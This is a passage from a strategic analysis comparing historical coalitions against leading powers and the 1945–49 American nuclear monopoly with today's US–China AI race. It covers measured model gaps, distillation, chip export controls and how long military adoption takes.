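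The last mechanism involved what Goddard calls ontological security, a state's confidence in its own identity. Austria and Russia were conservative monarchies that ruled many nationalities and feared national revolutions. Bismarck presented Prussia as a partner in defending monarchy and treaties, and he chose his words carefully. When the German Confederation was about to send troops into Holstein, Prussia insisted on calling the operation an "execution" instead of an "occupation", because only "execution" implied acceptance of the Danish king's title.

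Other explanations for the powers' inaction are plausible. Russia was still recovering from its defeat in the Crimean War, and Prussia had supported it during the Polish revolt of 1863. Britain had just offended France by rejecting its plan for a European congress, and the British army was too small to fight on the continent alone. The British cabinet was divided, and Queen Victoria favoured the German side, although she had also done so in 1848. In *The Preemptive Paradox*, Treistman (2017) argues more generally that great powers worry less about rising states than about existing rivals. In the 1860s many governments still considered France the most likely threat to peace in Europe.

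Goddard's argument explains Austria's choice best, since Austria helped a rival expand in a war that went against Austrian interests. The treaty did not restrain Prussia for long. Denmark gave up both duchies within the year, and in 1866 Prussia used a quarrel over them as a pretext for war with Austria.

In Bismarck's wars, speed mattered at least as much as justification. Prussia defeated Austria in seven weeks, before France could decide what to do, and Bismarck persuaded his king to demand no Austrian territory. In 1870 he let France declare war first, then had *The Times* publish an old draft treaty in which France had sought Belgium. Its publication helped keep Britain neutral. France fought on through the winter, and Bismarck feared that other states would take advantage of the delay, according to the New York Journal of Books' review of *Bismarck's War*.

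Contemporary judgements of Prussia were mixed. Cooper and Cooper's *Dreadnoughts Without Wheels* describes an 1864 cartoon in the British magazine *Punch*, "Brigands dividing the spoil", in which Prussia takes the largest share. Bismarck therefore lacked full legitimacy, but his legal argument was good enough to divide his potential opponents.

After 1871 Bismarck declared Germany satisfied, but it had taken Alsace and part of Lorraine from France, and Frendem describes their recovery as the obsession of French foreign policy for the next 47 years. When German newspapers hinted at another war against France in 1875, Britain and Russia warned Berlin against it. Bismarck later recalled a French newspaper's remark that he suffered from "le cauchemar des coalitions", the nightmare of coalitions, and called the worry entirely justified for a German minister (Mitchell (2023) opens with the passage).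 He responded by making alliances with Austria-Hungary and Italy and a secret neutrality treaty with Russia, and France had no great-power ally while he held office.

### Wilhelmine Germany

Wilhelm II dismissed Bismarck in 1890 and let Germany's treaty with Russia lapse. France and Russia reached a political understanding in 1891, drafted a military convention in 1892 and had an alliance in force by 1894. Each promised to fight if Germany attacked the other. A partnership between a republic and an autocracy had seemed so unlikely that the tsar caused a sensation when he stood bareheaded for the *Marseillaise*, the French revolutionary anthem.

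Bismarck's own policies had helped push Russia toward France. In 1887 he stopped the German central bank from accepting Russian bonds as security for loans, and Russia turned to investors in Paris. His alliance with Austria-Hungary had also tied Germany to the Austrian side of the rivalry with Russia in the Balkans. In Frendem's theory, this is a general drawback of alliances, because a state that gains an ally may also gain that ally's enemies.

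Germany meanwhile kept growing, and by 1913 it made more steel than Britain, France and Russia together. It had also begun building a large battle fleet in 1898. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. Neither agreement mentioned Germany or obliged Britain to fight, and both made sense as ways to reduce the cost of defending an empire. Treistman observes that balance-of-power theories do not specify how soon a coalition should form, which makes it hard to say whether British policy before 1914 supports them.

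Germany's attempts to split Britain and France drew them closer together. In 1905 Wilhelm II landed in Morocco to challenge French influence there, and his government demanded an international conference. Austria-Hungary was the only great power at the conference to stand by Germany. British and French officers began secret talks about fighting a war together.

British officials disagreed about how to judge German conduct. In a memorandum of January 1907, the diplomat Eyre Crowe argued that Germany might be seeking hegemony deliberately or merely drifting towards it, and that Britain had to prepare the same way for both. Thomas Sanderson, the recently retired head of the Foreign Office, thought this unfair and pointed out that to foreigners the British Empire must look like a giant sprawling across the globe. Crowe's view fits the claim that power alone provokes coalitions, since he would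 have opposed a stronger Germany whatever it intended.

Bismarck was a more careful diplomat than Wilhelm II, but he also led a weaker country for most of his career. Prussia in 1864 could not have threatened all of Europe, whereas Germany in 1907 might have. People often use the contrast between the two men as a lesson in restraint, but because conduct and power changed together, we cannot tell from the comparison how much each contributed to the coalition against Germany.

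### What coalitions did to leaders

France and Germany suffered from their coalitions in similar ways:

- They had to fight on several fronts. Napoleon invaded Russia while more than 200,000 of his troops were tied down in Spain. In August 1914 Germany took two army corps from its advance on Paris to defend East Prussia, and they arrived too late for the battle there and missed the one near Paris.
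- They lost trade and finance. The British navy cut French ports such as Bordeaux off from their overseas commerce. A century later it kept food and fertiliser from Germany, while Britain and France could still buy from the United States and borrow there.
- Their allies defected. Bavaria left Napoleon a week before Leipzig, and Saxon troops changed sides during the battle. Italy had been Germany's ally since 1882, but it stayed neutral in 1914 and joined the other side the following year.
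- They became exhausted. In 1813 France called up young men a year or two before they were due to serve. Germany lost close to a million soldiers killed, wounded or captured in its offensives between March and July 1918, as American troops were arriving by the hundred thousand each month.

Several of these losses followed from the leader's own efforts to break the coalition. The blockade of British trade gave Napoleon much of his reason to fight in Spain and Russia. In 1914 Germany expected a war with both France and Russia, so it planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilise. The plan required an advance through Belgium, whose neutrality Britain had promised to protect in a treaty of 1839. This gave a divided British cabinet a reason to go to war. Britain had not acted on a treaty promise to Denmark in 1864, when Prussia claimed to be upholding the treaty,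 but Germany had no comparable excuse in Belgium.

Germany made a similar calculation in 1917. Its naval staff estimated that submarines could force Britain to make peace within five months by sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month. The staff accepted that unrestricted attacks would probably bring the United States into the war, but expected to win before American help could matter. In this report's terms, they believed that *C* was shorter than *R*. The submarines exceeded their target that spring, but the United States declared war in April, and shipping losses fell after Britain organised its merchant ships into escorted convoys.

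Pressure from a coalition can therefore push a leading state into gambles that enlarge the coalition. Qin mostly avoided this by bribing its opponents and fighting them one at a time. It overreached only after its victory, when the First Emperor sent armies beyond the old frontiers and imposed taxes and labour that his subjects could not bear.

### Few cases and slow technologies

We cannot tell from four famous cases how often any of this happens. Hui describes five much less well-known states that sought to dominate ancient China before Qin, all of which failed. Cases in which no coalition formed get even less attention. Treistman notes that the United States came to dominate its own region without resistance from the existing great powers. Levy shows that scholars have drawn up different lists even of the largest wars, and the historian Arnold Toynbee classed the Second World War as merely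 "supplemental".

The durations also depend on the starting date. The allies' response to Napoleon took twenty years from the start of the wars, but six from 1807, when he defeated Russia and had no great-power opponent left on the continent. Wilhelmine Germany faced an alliance 23 years after unification, or four years after it dropped its treaty with Russia.

All four leaders relied on advantages that grew slowly and that their rivals could see. Prussia adopted a breech-loading rifle in 1841, used it to great effect against Austria in 1866, and faced a better French rifle in 1870. Britain commissioned the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany had a battleship of the same type within three years. None of these leaders had a weapon as sudden in its effects as the atomic bomb. Their rivals could lose a war, study why, and try again with better weapons and allies.

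A lead in AI that became decisive within months might not leave rivals time for a second attempt at forming a coalition. In 1813, Austria took about eight months to decide to fight Napoleon, even though he had already lost most of his army.

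## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years. It destroyed Hiroshima with one on 6 August 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test its own until 29 August 1949. This monopoly is the nearest precedent for a sudden lead in military AI, and the United States did not turn it into lasting control. The monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb or loosen the Soviet hold on Eastern Europe.

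### A small arsenal

The monopoly looked stronger from outside than it was. The government kept the number of bombs so secret that in 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the country's atomic energy law, complained that only a few officials knew whether it had five, fifty or five hundred (his speech is in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010)). Figures that the government later declassified give 50 bombs at the end of 1948. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives higher numbers, but both series grow fastest near the end of the monopoly:

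| Year | Bombs, official count | Bombs, Gartner's count | Ability to deliver them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | One bomber group trained for atomic attack |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 27 B-29 bombers available at any one time |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | Five to six days needed to mount an attack |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | About 60 modified bombers |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | More than 120 modified bombers by January |

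In April 1947 the United States had parts for about seven atomic bombs, none fully assembled. By the official count, it had 170 bombs at the end of 1949, the year the monopoly ended, and had added 120 of them that year.

Delivering the bombs was also slow. According to USAF-SIG's *History of Strategic Air Command*, crews in 1947 and 1948 had to collect them from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission and fly them to forward bases before they could attack. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, points out that a war in Europe might have been over before they arrived.

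The rest of the American armed forces were shrinking. In the five months after Japan's surrender, the army fell from eight million to four million and the navy lost more than half its wartime manpower, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). The Soviet Union also demobilised, but it kept enough troops in Germany and Eastern Europe to threaten the whole continent.

In December 1948, American planners adopted a war plan that called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities, more than twice as many bombs as the United States had that month by the official count. A committee of senior officers reported in May 1949 that even a completely successful attack would not defeat the Soviet Union. The attack would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, but the Soviet army could still overrun Western Europe.

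### The Soviet programme and the American forecasts

American officials disagreed from the start about how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American war research, warned that any country with good scientists could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the bomb, thought it might take the Soviet Union twenty.

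Bush and Conant were right, but the official forecasts moved away from their view. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), intelligence analysts in October 1946 expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. They repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the test.

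The analysts' largest mistake was to believe that a shortage of uranium would hold back the Soviet programme. They believed this because the United States and Britain had gained control of most of the known rich ore outside the Soviet Union and had restricted exports of equipment. But a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his plant was making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. Shipments reached 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use in such quantities except to make uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts trusted prewar geological surveys over this evidence. The Soviet Union was in fact mining poor ore at home and taking better ore from Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany.

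They also underestimated how far the programme had got. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviet Union had at best a small experimental reactor. The United States had reached that stage in December 1942 and tested a bomb two years and seven months later. At the same pace, the earliest date for a Soviet test was January 1950. But the first Soviet reactor had started up in December 1946, and the American pace from then leads to August 1949, the month the Soviet Union tested its bomb.

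Stalin's spies had told him about the Manhattan Project, and a small Soviet project was under way by early 1943. Two weeks after Hiroshima, he put Lavrentiy Beria, the former head of his secret police, in charge of a crash programme, which used prison labour and captured German specialists as well as the best Soviet physicists. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, had already given the Soviets the design of the Nagasaki bomb. Lobner, in *CIA's 1950 Nuclear Security Assessments After the Soviet's First Nuclear Test*, thinks the first Soviet bomb may have been very similar to it. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The bombing of Hiroshima had also revealed the most valuable secret, that a bomb would work.

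The main response therefore came from one state, the Soviet Union, building up its own capabilities. It had noticed the danger before the United States had a lead and needed no one else's agreement to act, so the only part of *R* left after August 1945 was the four years it took to build the bomb.

### The case for preventive war

Some Americans and Britons wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. In early 1946 Groves wrote that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy the atomic plants of any country that was not a firm ally. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed attacking the Soviet Union only if it refused international control of atomic energy. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition, told the American ambassador in London that the West should order the Soviet Union out of Berlin and eastern Germany and raze Soviet cities if it refused.

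Gentile found that the idea of preventive war also became widespread among American military planners after 1945. But leaders were often cryptic about it because attacking first went against a powerful American ideal.

Formal models of power shifts give a state a reason to fight before its advantage disappears, and George Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) examines why the United States did not. One reason is that an attack would probably have failed. Before 1949 the United States did not have enough bombs to disarm the Soviet Union and did not know where all the Soviet atomic plants were. An attack would have started a war in which the United States lost Western Europe and then had to invade the continent again.

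The forecasts made delay seem safe, because an official who believed in 1948 that the monopoly would last until 1953 had little reason to start a war right away. Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the text of the July 1948 forecast, even reported that the highest Soviet authority had been disturbed by the lack of progress the previous summer.

Washington also depended on its allies. B-29s could not reach most Soviet targets from the United States and return, so they needed bases in Britain and elsewhere. Until January 1948, a secret wartime agreement required the United States to get British consent before using the bomb against anyone. Few voters in either country wanted another war so soon after the last one.

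President Truman also had moral objections. In July 1948 the armed forces asked for custody of the bombs, and he refused. He told his advisers that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people.

The debate over preventive war was most intense after the monopoly ended. Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"*, a study of American strategy from 1949 to 1954, found that preventive-war thinking was surprisingly widespread. The Soviet test had shown that time was short, while the American arsenal was finally becoming large. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly proposed starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the State Department disowned the speech. Days later the air force suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, who had boasted that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week. Truman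 told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

NSC-68, the government's main strategy paper of 1950, rejected a surprise attack because many Americans would find it repugnant and because atomic bombing alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender. Before 1949, both the moral and the military reason favored restraint, so we cannot separate their effects. The following years are better evidence that moral and political objections mattered, because the United States soon had hundreds of bombs to the Soviet Union's handful and still did not attack. But by then the Soviet Union could have used its few bombs on London or Paris, so fear of retaliation was also a reason for restraint.

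### The Baruch Plan

The United States also tried to turn its monopoly into an arrangement other countries would accept. In early 1946, a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted a plan that became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after the two officials who oversaw it (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). Under the plan, an international authority would control the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants. Any national plant of that kind would be a violation, so countries would not have to rely on inspectors to catch cheating inside national programmes.

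Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had chosen to present the plan, made it harsher. He wanted guaranteed punishment for violators, which no Security Council veto could block. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working. He introduced the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946 as "a choice between the quick and the dead" (reprinted in Williams 2005).

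Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their bombs within three months, and then discuss how to enforce the ban. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and abandon its programme while the United States still had bombs. The United States, under Gromyko's plan, would have had to destroy its bombs with no means of checking what was happening in Soviet laboratories. Each government was asking the other to give up its advantage first, a nearly pure example of the commitment problem. The United States also weakened its case by testing two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks.

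The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote gave the plan legitimacy among countries that were mostly friendly to Washington, but the plan could not work without Soviet participation. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance (summarised in Hatz, 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*).

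Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe consider several causes each sufficient to explain its failure, and they write that the American administration had itself lost hope by mid-1946. Stalin had ordered his crash programme to build a bomb ten months before Baruch presented the plan. He would have had to stop that programme in exchange for a promise from a body in which the United States could usually count on a majority.

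### Why Western Europe joined the monopolist

Stalin responded to the bomb by refusing to look frightened. He said in September 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to scare people with weak nerves, and he tightened his control of Eastern Europe despite the American monopoly. That control gave him uranium and a buffer against invasion, and it kept his army within reach of Western Europe. Soviet troops had occupied most of the region before Hiroshima, so his control there was not mainly a reaction to the bomb.

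Western European governments sought an alliance with the one country that had atomic weapons because they feared the Soviet army. In February 1948 communists seized power in Czechoslovakia. Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a defence treaty the next month, and the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, pressed Washington to commit to defending them. In June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, apparently undeterred by the American bomb. Truman sent B-29s to Britain as a warning, although none of those aircraft could carry atomic weapons. Ten European countries joined the United States and Canada in founding NATO in April 1949.

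This was external balancing against the Soviet Union, the nearer threat, as Levy and Thompson's findings would lead us to expect. American aid and consultation made the choice easier, but the Europeans also needed the monopoly because they had nothing else to offset the Soviet army. Leaving would have been difficult for the Americans too. *Stuck Onshore* (2024) points out that if a state prepares its allies to defend themselves before it withdraws, a rival may attack before they are ready.

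Stalin's coalition consisted largely of governments he had installed, and Yugoslavia left it in 1948. China became his ally only in February 1950, after the monopoly had ended.

Even Britain, the closest American partner, decided in January 1947 to make its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. British scientists had helped to build the American bomb, but in 1946 Congress forbade the US government to share atomic information with other countries. This attempt to protect the secret gave an ally a reason to build a rival programme, although British ministers also wanted a bomb for status.

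### How far the comparison with AI holds

The historian Niall Ferguson is among those who think the United States is again in a position like the one it held from August 1945 to August 1949, though he calls the analogy imperfect (Ferguson 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). His main example is Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic that can find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. He fears that China will act before the United States can use such a system against it, most likely by taking control of Taiwan and its chip factories. He also sees much less self-restraint in Washington now than under Truman. That comparison gives Truman somewhat too much credit, since for most of the monopoly he lacked the means to win a preventive war against the Soviet Union.

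Many researchers reject the analogy. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collected the usual objections, which are that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that outsiders find it hard to detect. Hatz replies that such differences can make a comparison useful, because they help show which policies will not carry over. The differences also affect *C* and *R* in opposite ways.

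The Manhattan Project had military guards, censors and isolated laboratories, but spies still stole its central design. AI companies work more openly and employ people from many countries. Toby Ord, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, concluded that even security as tight as Los Alamos's would leave rival teams close behind. American secrecy also alienated Britain in the 1940s, and Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can damage both deliberation at home and trust abroad.

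AI can be copied faster than the atomic bomb was. Fuchs could hand over drawings, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and separate plutonium. A trained AI model is a working product, so a government that steals one can run it at once if it has enough chips. Legitimate imitation is also quick. According to Ferguson, Anthropic estimated that others would match Mythos within six to eighteen months. The Soviet Union also caught up faster on thermonuclear weapons than on the atomic bomb, though not as fast as it seemed. It tested a thermonuclear device nine months after the United States did, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, but it did not test a comparable two-stage bomb until 1955.

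Chips may now play the part that uranium ore played then. They are scarce and hard to make, and the United States restricts their export, which can slow a rival, as the shortage of good ore probably did. But the analysts of 1948 went wrong by using the ore shortage to predict when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, and anyone who estimates Chinese progress from known chip supplies could make the same mistake.

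The American government owned every bomb and the plants that made them. Truman could decide by himself whether to use the monopoly, and no company could sell the bombs. Private AI companies, by contrast, earn money by selling access to customers, including customers abroad. These sales make a true monopoly harder to keep, but they also give other countries a share of the benefits, which the bomb did not give anyone outside the United States.

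A stock of atomic bombs did not help physicists design the next one, but AI systems already help develop their successors. For this reason, advocates of primacy quoted by Amadori and colleagues think a leader in AI could keep its advantage indefinitely. Zaidi and Dafoe add that more nuclear weapons bring little benefit once a state can reliably retaliate, whereas there is no obvious level at which better AI stops being useful. If they are right, it would not be enough for a follower in AI to reach a fixed standard, as the Soviet Union did in 1949.

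After Hiroshima, everyone knew what an atomic bomb did. Stalin hoped to hide the first Soviet test so that the Americans would not speed up their own programme (Military Online, *JOE-1*, 2009). But an American aircraft picked up radioactive dust over the northern Pacific, and by 9 September 1949 Truman had a report suggesting an atomic explosion in Asia, according to Burr. A company can test a powerful AI model inside a data centre without leaving any such trace. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so verifying limits on AI would require access to a country's military and economic secrets. An AI version of the Baruch Plan would therefore need more intrusive inspections than the ones Stalin refused.

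Analysts also disagree about when such a deal becomes possible. Ferguson thinks China has reason to negotiate now because it is behind and vulnerable. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only once each was vulnerable to the other. The 1940s support their view, since Stalin was behind and chose to catch up before making a deal. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that targeted, partial enforcement may be more feasible than one powerful monopoly on a dangerous technology.

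Some of the reasons for American restraint would not apply to a leader in AI. A shortage of weapons held Truman back for three years, but a government can copy software as fast as it can find chips to run it. Truman also recoiled from killing civilians. An AI-enabled attack that disabled a rival's missiles and communications might kill few people at first, so a president with the same scruples could find it much easier to order.

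## How long an AI lead lasts and whether it can be made permanent

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, while most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese AI models four to eight months behind the best American ones. A leading state that needs longer than that to secure its position has to prolong its lead, or turn it into an advantage that a rival with equally good models could not undo.

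### Measuring the frontier gap

The research organisation Epoch AI compares AI models using an index that combines many tests. Every model at the frontier of that index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

Epoch AI has also compared closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were four months behind on average. Many of the leading open-weight models came from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai.

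CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ))

which is 50 percent when the two are equal. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the test results. On the scale it publishes, the American model GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5 had about fourteen times the odds. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 had a 93 percent chance.

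CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own results suggested only two. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. Both V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent or more on competition mathematics, which left little room for a gap. On a private programming test that developers could not have prepared for, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI is part of a government that would like its export controls to look effective, but it fixed its set of tests before it saw the results.

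In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put a newer Chinese model six months behind overall and four months behind on cyber tasks, such as breaking into computers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, similarly found open-weight models four to seven months behind on such tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a slightly longer gap for the next version of the Chinese model.

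| Source | Period or date | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese and American models, overall | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, overall | 4 on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, overall | 8 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | 6 |
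| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | Second half of 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 |

A small lead in user rankings of AI models can hide a large lead in ability. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the gap between American models and their rivals as "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 percent, according to Business Today (2026). *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) attributes that figure to Arena, a website that ranks models by which answers its users prefer. Most users do not ask for anything that only the strongest model can do, so most of their votes do not test that extra ability.

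The size of the American lead over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, depends on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's text ranking. A week after the release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) showed a much larger gap in hacking. The institutes gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The leading models found a way to run any code they liked in about 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. These tests are much more informative than Arena for comparing military potential.

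A gap measured in months can shrink while the difference in ability grows. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Kimi K3 was six months behind, a smaller gap than for earlier Chinese models, but added that "the months are denser now". The first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI's index of the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for models without this ability. A seven-month gap at the slower pace is 3.5 points, while a four-month gap at the faster pace is 4.7. Epoch measured an even larger difference of 8 points in early 2026, because American companies had just released several much stronger models.

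None of these figures covers models that companies have not released, and outsiders rarely know how long companies hold a model back. Suppose an American company uses a new model internally for four months before releasing it, while a Chinese company waits one month. The gap between the two companies is then three months longer than the gap between their public releases.

### What shortens the gap and what lengthens it

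Distillation is a cheap way to catch up. A developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains a weaker model to give similar answers. The developer needs only the stronger model's outputs, which any paying customer can get. Elbaum cites a 2023 demonstration in which Stanford researchers spent $600 on a model that followed instructions about as well as the stronger model. But the researchers started from a model that Meta had already trained, at a cost Elbaum puts at $82,000. A country that relies on distillation therefore still needs chips and engineers to build the weaker model.

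Distillation also works only on abilities that the stronger model displays. A developer that depends on it has to wait for each new release, so it can follow closely but will find it hard to overtake. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than in general rankings. Plausibly, the public versions of American models provide few examples to copy because they refuse many hacking requests, whereas the institutes tested those models with some safeguards switched off.

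Theft can close the gap faster, because it yields a finished model. Knowledge also spreads legally through published papers, open-weight models and researchers who change jobs. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale suspects that such leaks are the main reason leading laboratories are so close together, and expects governments to restrict them as AI becomes more important to national security.

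Chip controls can prolong a lead. The United States began restricting exports of its most advanced AI chips to China in 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in foreign data centres and use them over the internet. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power this way.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports the early effects, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies. Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation, and the chip rule could delay the model until 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses all its foreign computing power.

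Longer intervals between releases increase the average gap, because a company's best model falls further behind until its next one appears. If a company is always four months behind on release day and releases a model every six months, it is between four and ten months behind, or seven on average. With a release every twelve months, the average is ten. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a possible gap of up to nine months, which is compatible with this pattern.

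These are forecasts from the first days of the rule, and Chinese companies have ways to adapt. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which the company says matches models three to four times its size. Chip controls also give Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise prefer American products. The rule may therefore lengthen the gap for a year or two and shorten it later. That would help the leader only if it could secure its lead in the meantime.

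### Whether a lead compounds

Advocates of primacy expect the leader's advantage to widen once AI does most AI research. If AI made research ten times as fast, a follower six months behind would be missing five years of discoveries at the old pace.

AI companies already use their models to write much of their software, and the models can work alone for longer than many people expected. Pimpale predicted that AI would complete several-day tasks in the early 2030s. The simulated network attack that Kimi K3 failed to complete in nine of ten attempts would take a human expert about 20 hours, or more than two working days. By July 2026, the two best American models had completed it in six and seven of their ten attempts. Attacking a network without active defenders is easier than inventing a new training method, but both require carrying out a long series of steps without help.

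Whether the leader pulls away depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Suppose each country's AI doubles in capability in its first six months, and the follower stays six months behind. The leader is twice as capable when the follower starts. If each doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before, the leader is almost nine times as capable two years after it started. If each takes 20 percent more time, it is only 1.6 times as capable, and its relative advantage keeps shrinking even though the follower is still six months behind.

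A shortage of computing power could slow the process even if AI systems never run out of ideas. Researchers have to test new methods by training models, which takes chips and time. Pimpale refers to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI speeds up a share *s* of the work by a factor *k*, the whole project goes faster by

1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If AI does 80 percent of the work a hundred times as fast, research as a whole is only 4.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could make research no more than five times as fast unless it also sped up the remaining 20 percent. A country with more chips can run more experiments at once, so American chip controls would matter most if AI did the research.

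Measurements of progress are inconclusive about compounding. Epoch AI's index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, but test scores measure research speed only indirectly. AISI observed some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Chinese models have not yet matched these two, and the time they take to do so will be better evidence about compounding than the gaps of 2025.

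A leader that wants its advantage to compound also has to decide whether to sell access to its best models. If it keeps them for its own researchers, rivals cannot distil them. But sales help pay for the next generation of chips, and a company that withholds its best model may lose customers to one that does not. A government could compensate the company, but the cost would rise with each model it asked the company to withhold.

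### From a better model to usable military power

An army does not become stronger on the day a laboratory finishes a model. Officials have to test it and approve it for secret networks, then buy it and connect it to other equipment. If it controls new weapons, factories have to make them in large numbers. Soldiers need training, and commanders have to work out what the new tools are good for, which armed forces call doctrine. The following times are rough estimates based on past programmes:

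| Step | In peacetime | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and security approval | 3 to 12 months | 2 to 6 weeks |
| Procurement | 1 to 3 years | 1 to 6 months |
| Production of drones and munitions in large numbers | 2 to 4 years | 6 to 24 months |
| Production of ships and submarines | 5 to 15 years | 3 to 8 years |
| Training | 1 to 2 years | 2 to 6 months |
| Doctrine and organisation | 5 to 10 years | 1 to 2 years |

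The Pentagon's order to field new models within 30 days would put the first step near the fast end of its range. Production has been harder to speed up. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, announced in August 2023, was meant to field thousands of cheap drones within two years but had delivered only hundreds by the deadline. War can speed up organisational change, as when Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones in 2024, two years after Russia's full-scale invasion.

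Many of these steps overlap, and the total time depends on the weapon. A model that finds flaws in an enemy's software needs no factory and could be in use within one to six months, before a rival had an equivalent. A large force of new drones would take one to three years even in an emergency. By then a rival six months behind would have had a similar model for at least six months and could be making drones of its own.

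The size of each country's industry may then matter more than the date of its first model. Suppose the leader makes 10,000 drones a month, and its rival starts six months later but makes 30,000 a month. The rival catches up nine months after the leader started. Pimpale thinks slower AI progress would favour China because it is the world's largest manufacturer.

Elbaum suggests that the Pentagon place officials inside AI companies and arrange to use important new models before anyone else. Three months of exclusive access would add three months to the fielded lead, as long as the armed forces were ready to use the models. It would also delay distillation by three months. However, the companies would lose sales, and allied governments would learn to expect the best models late.

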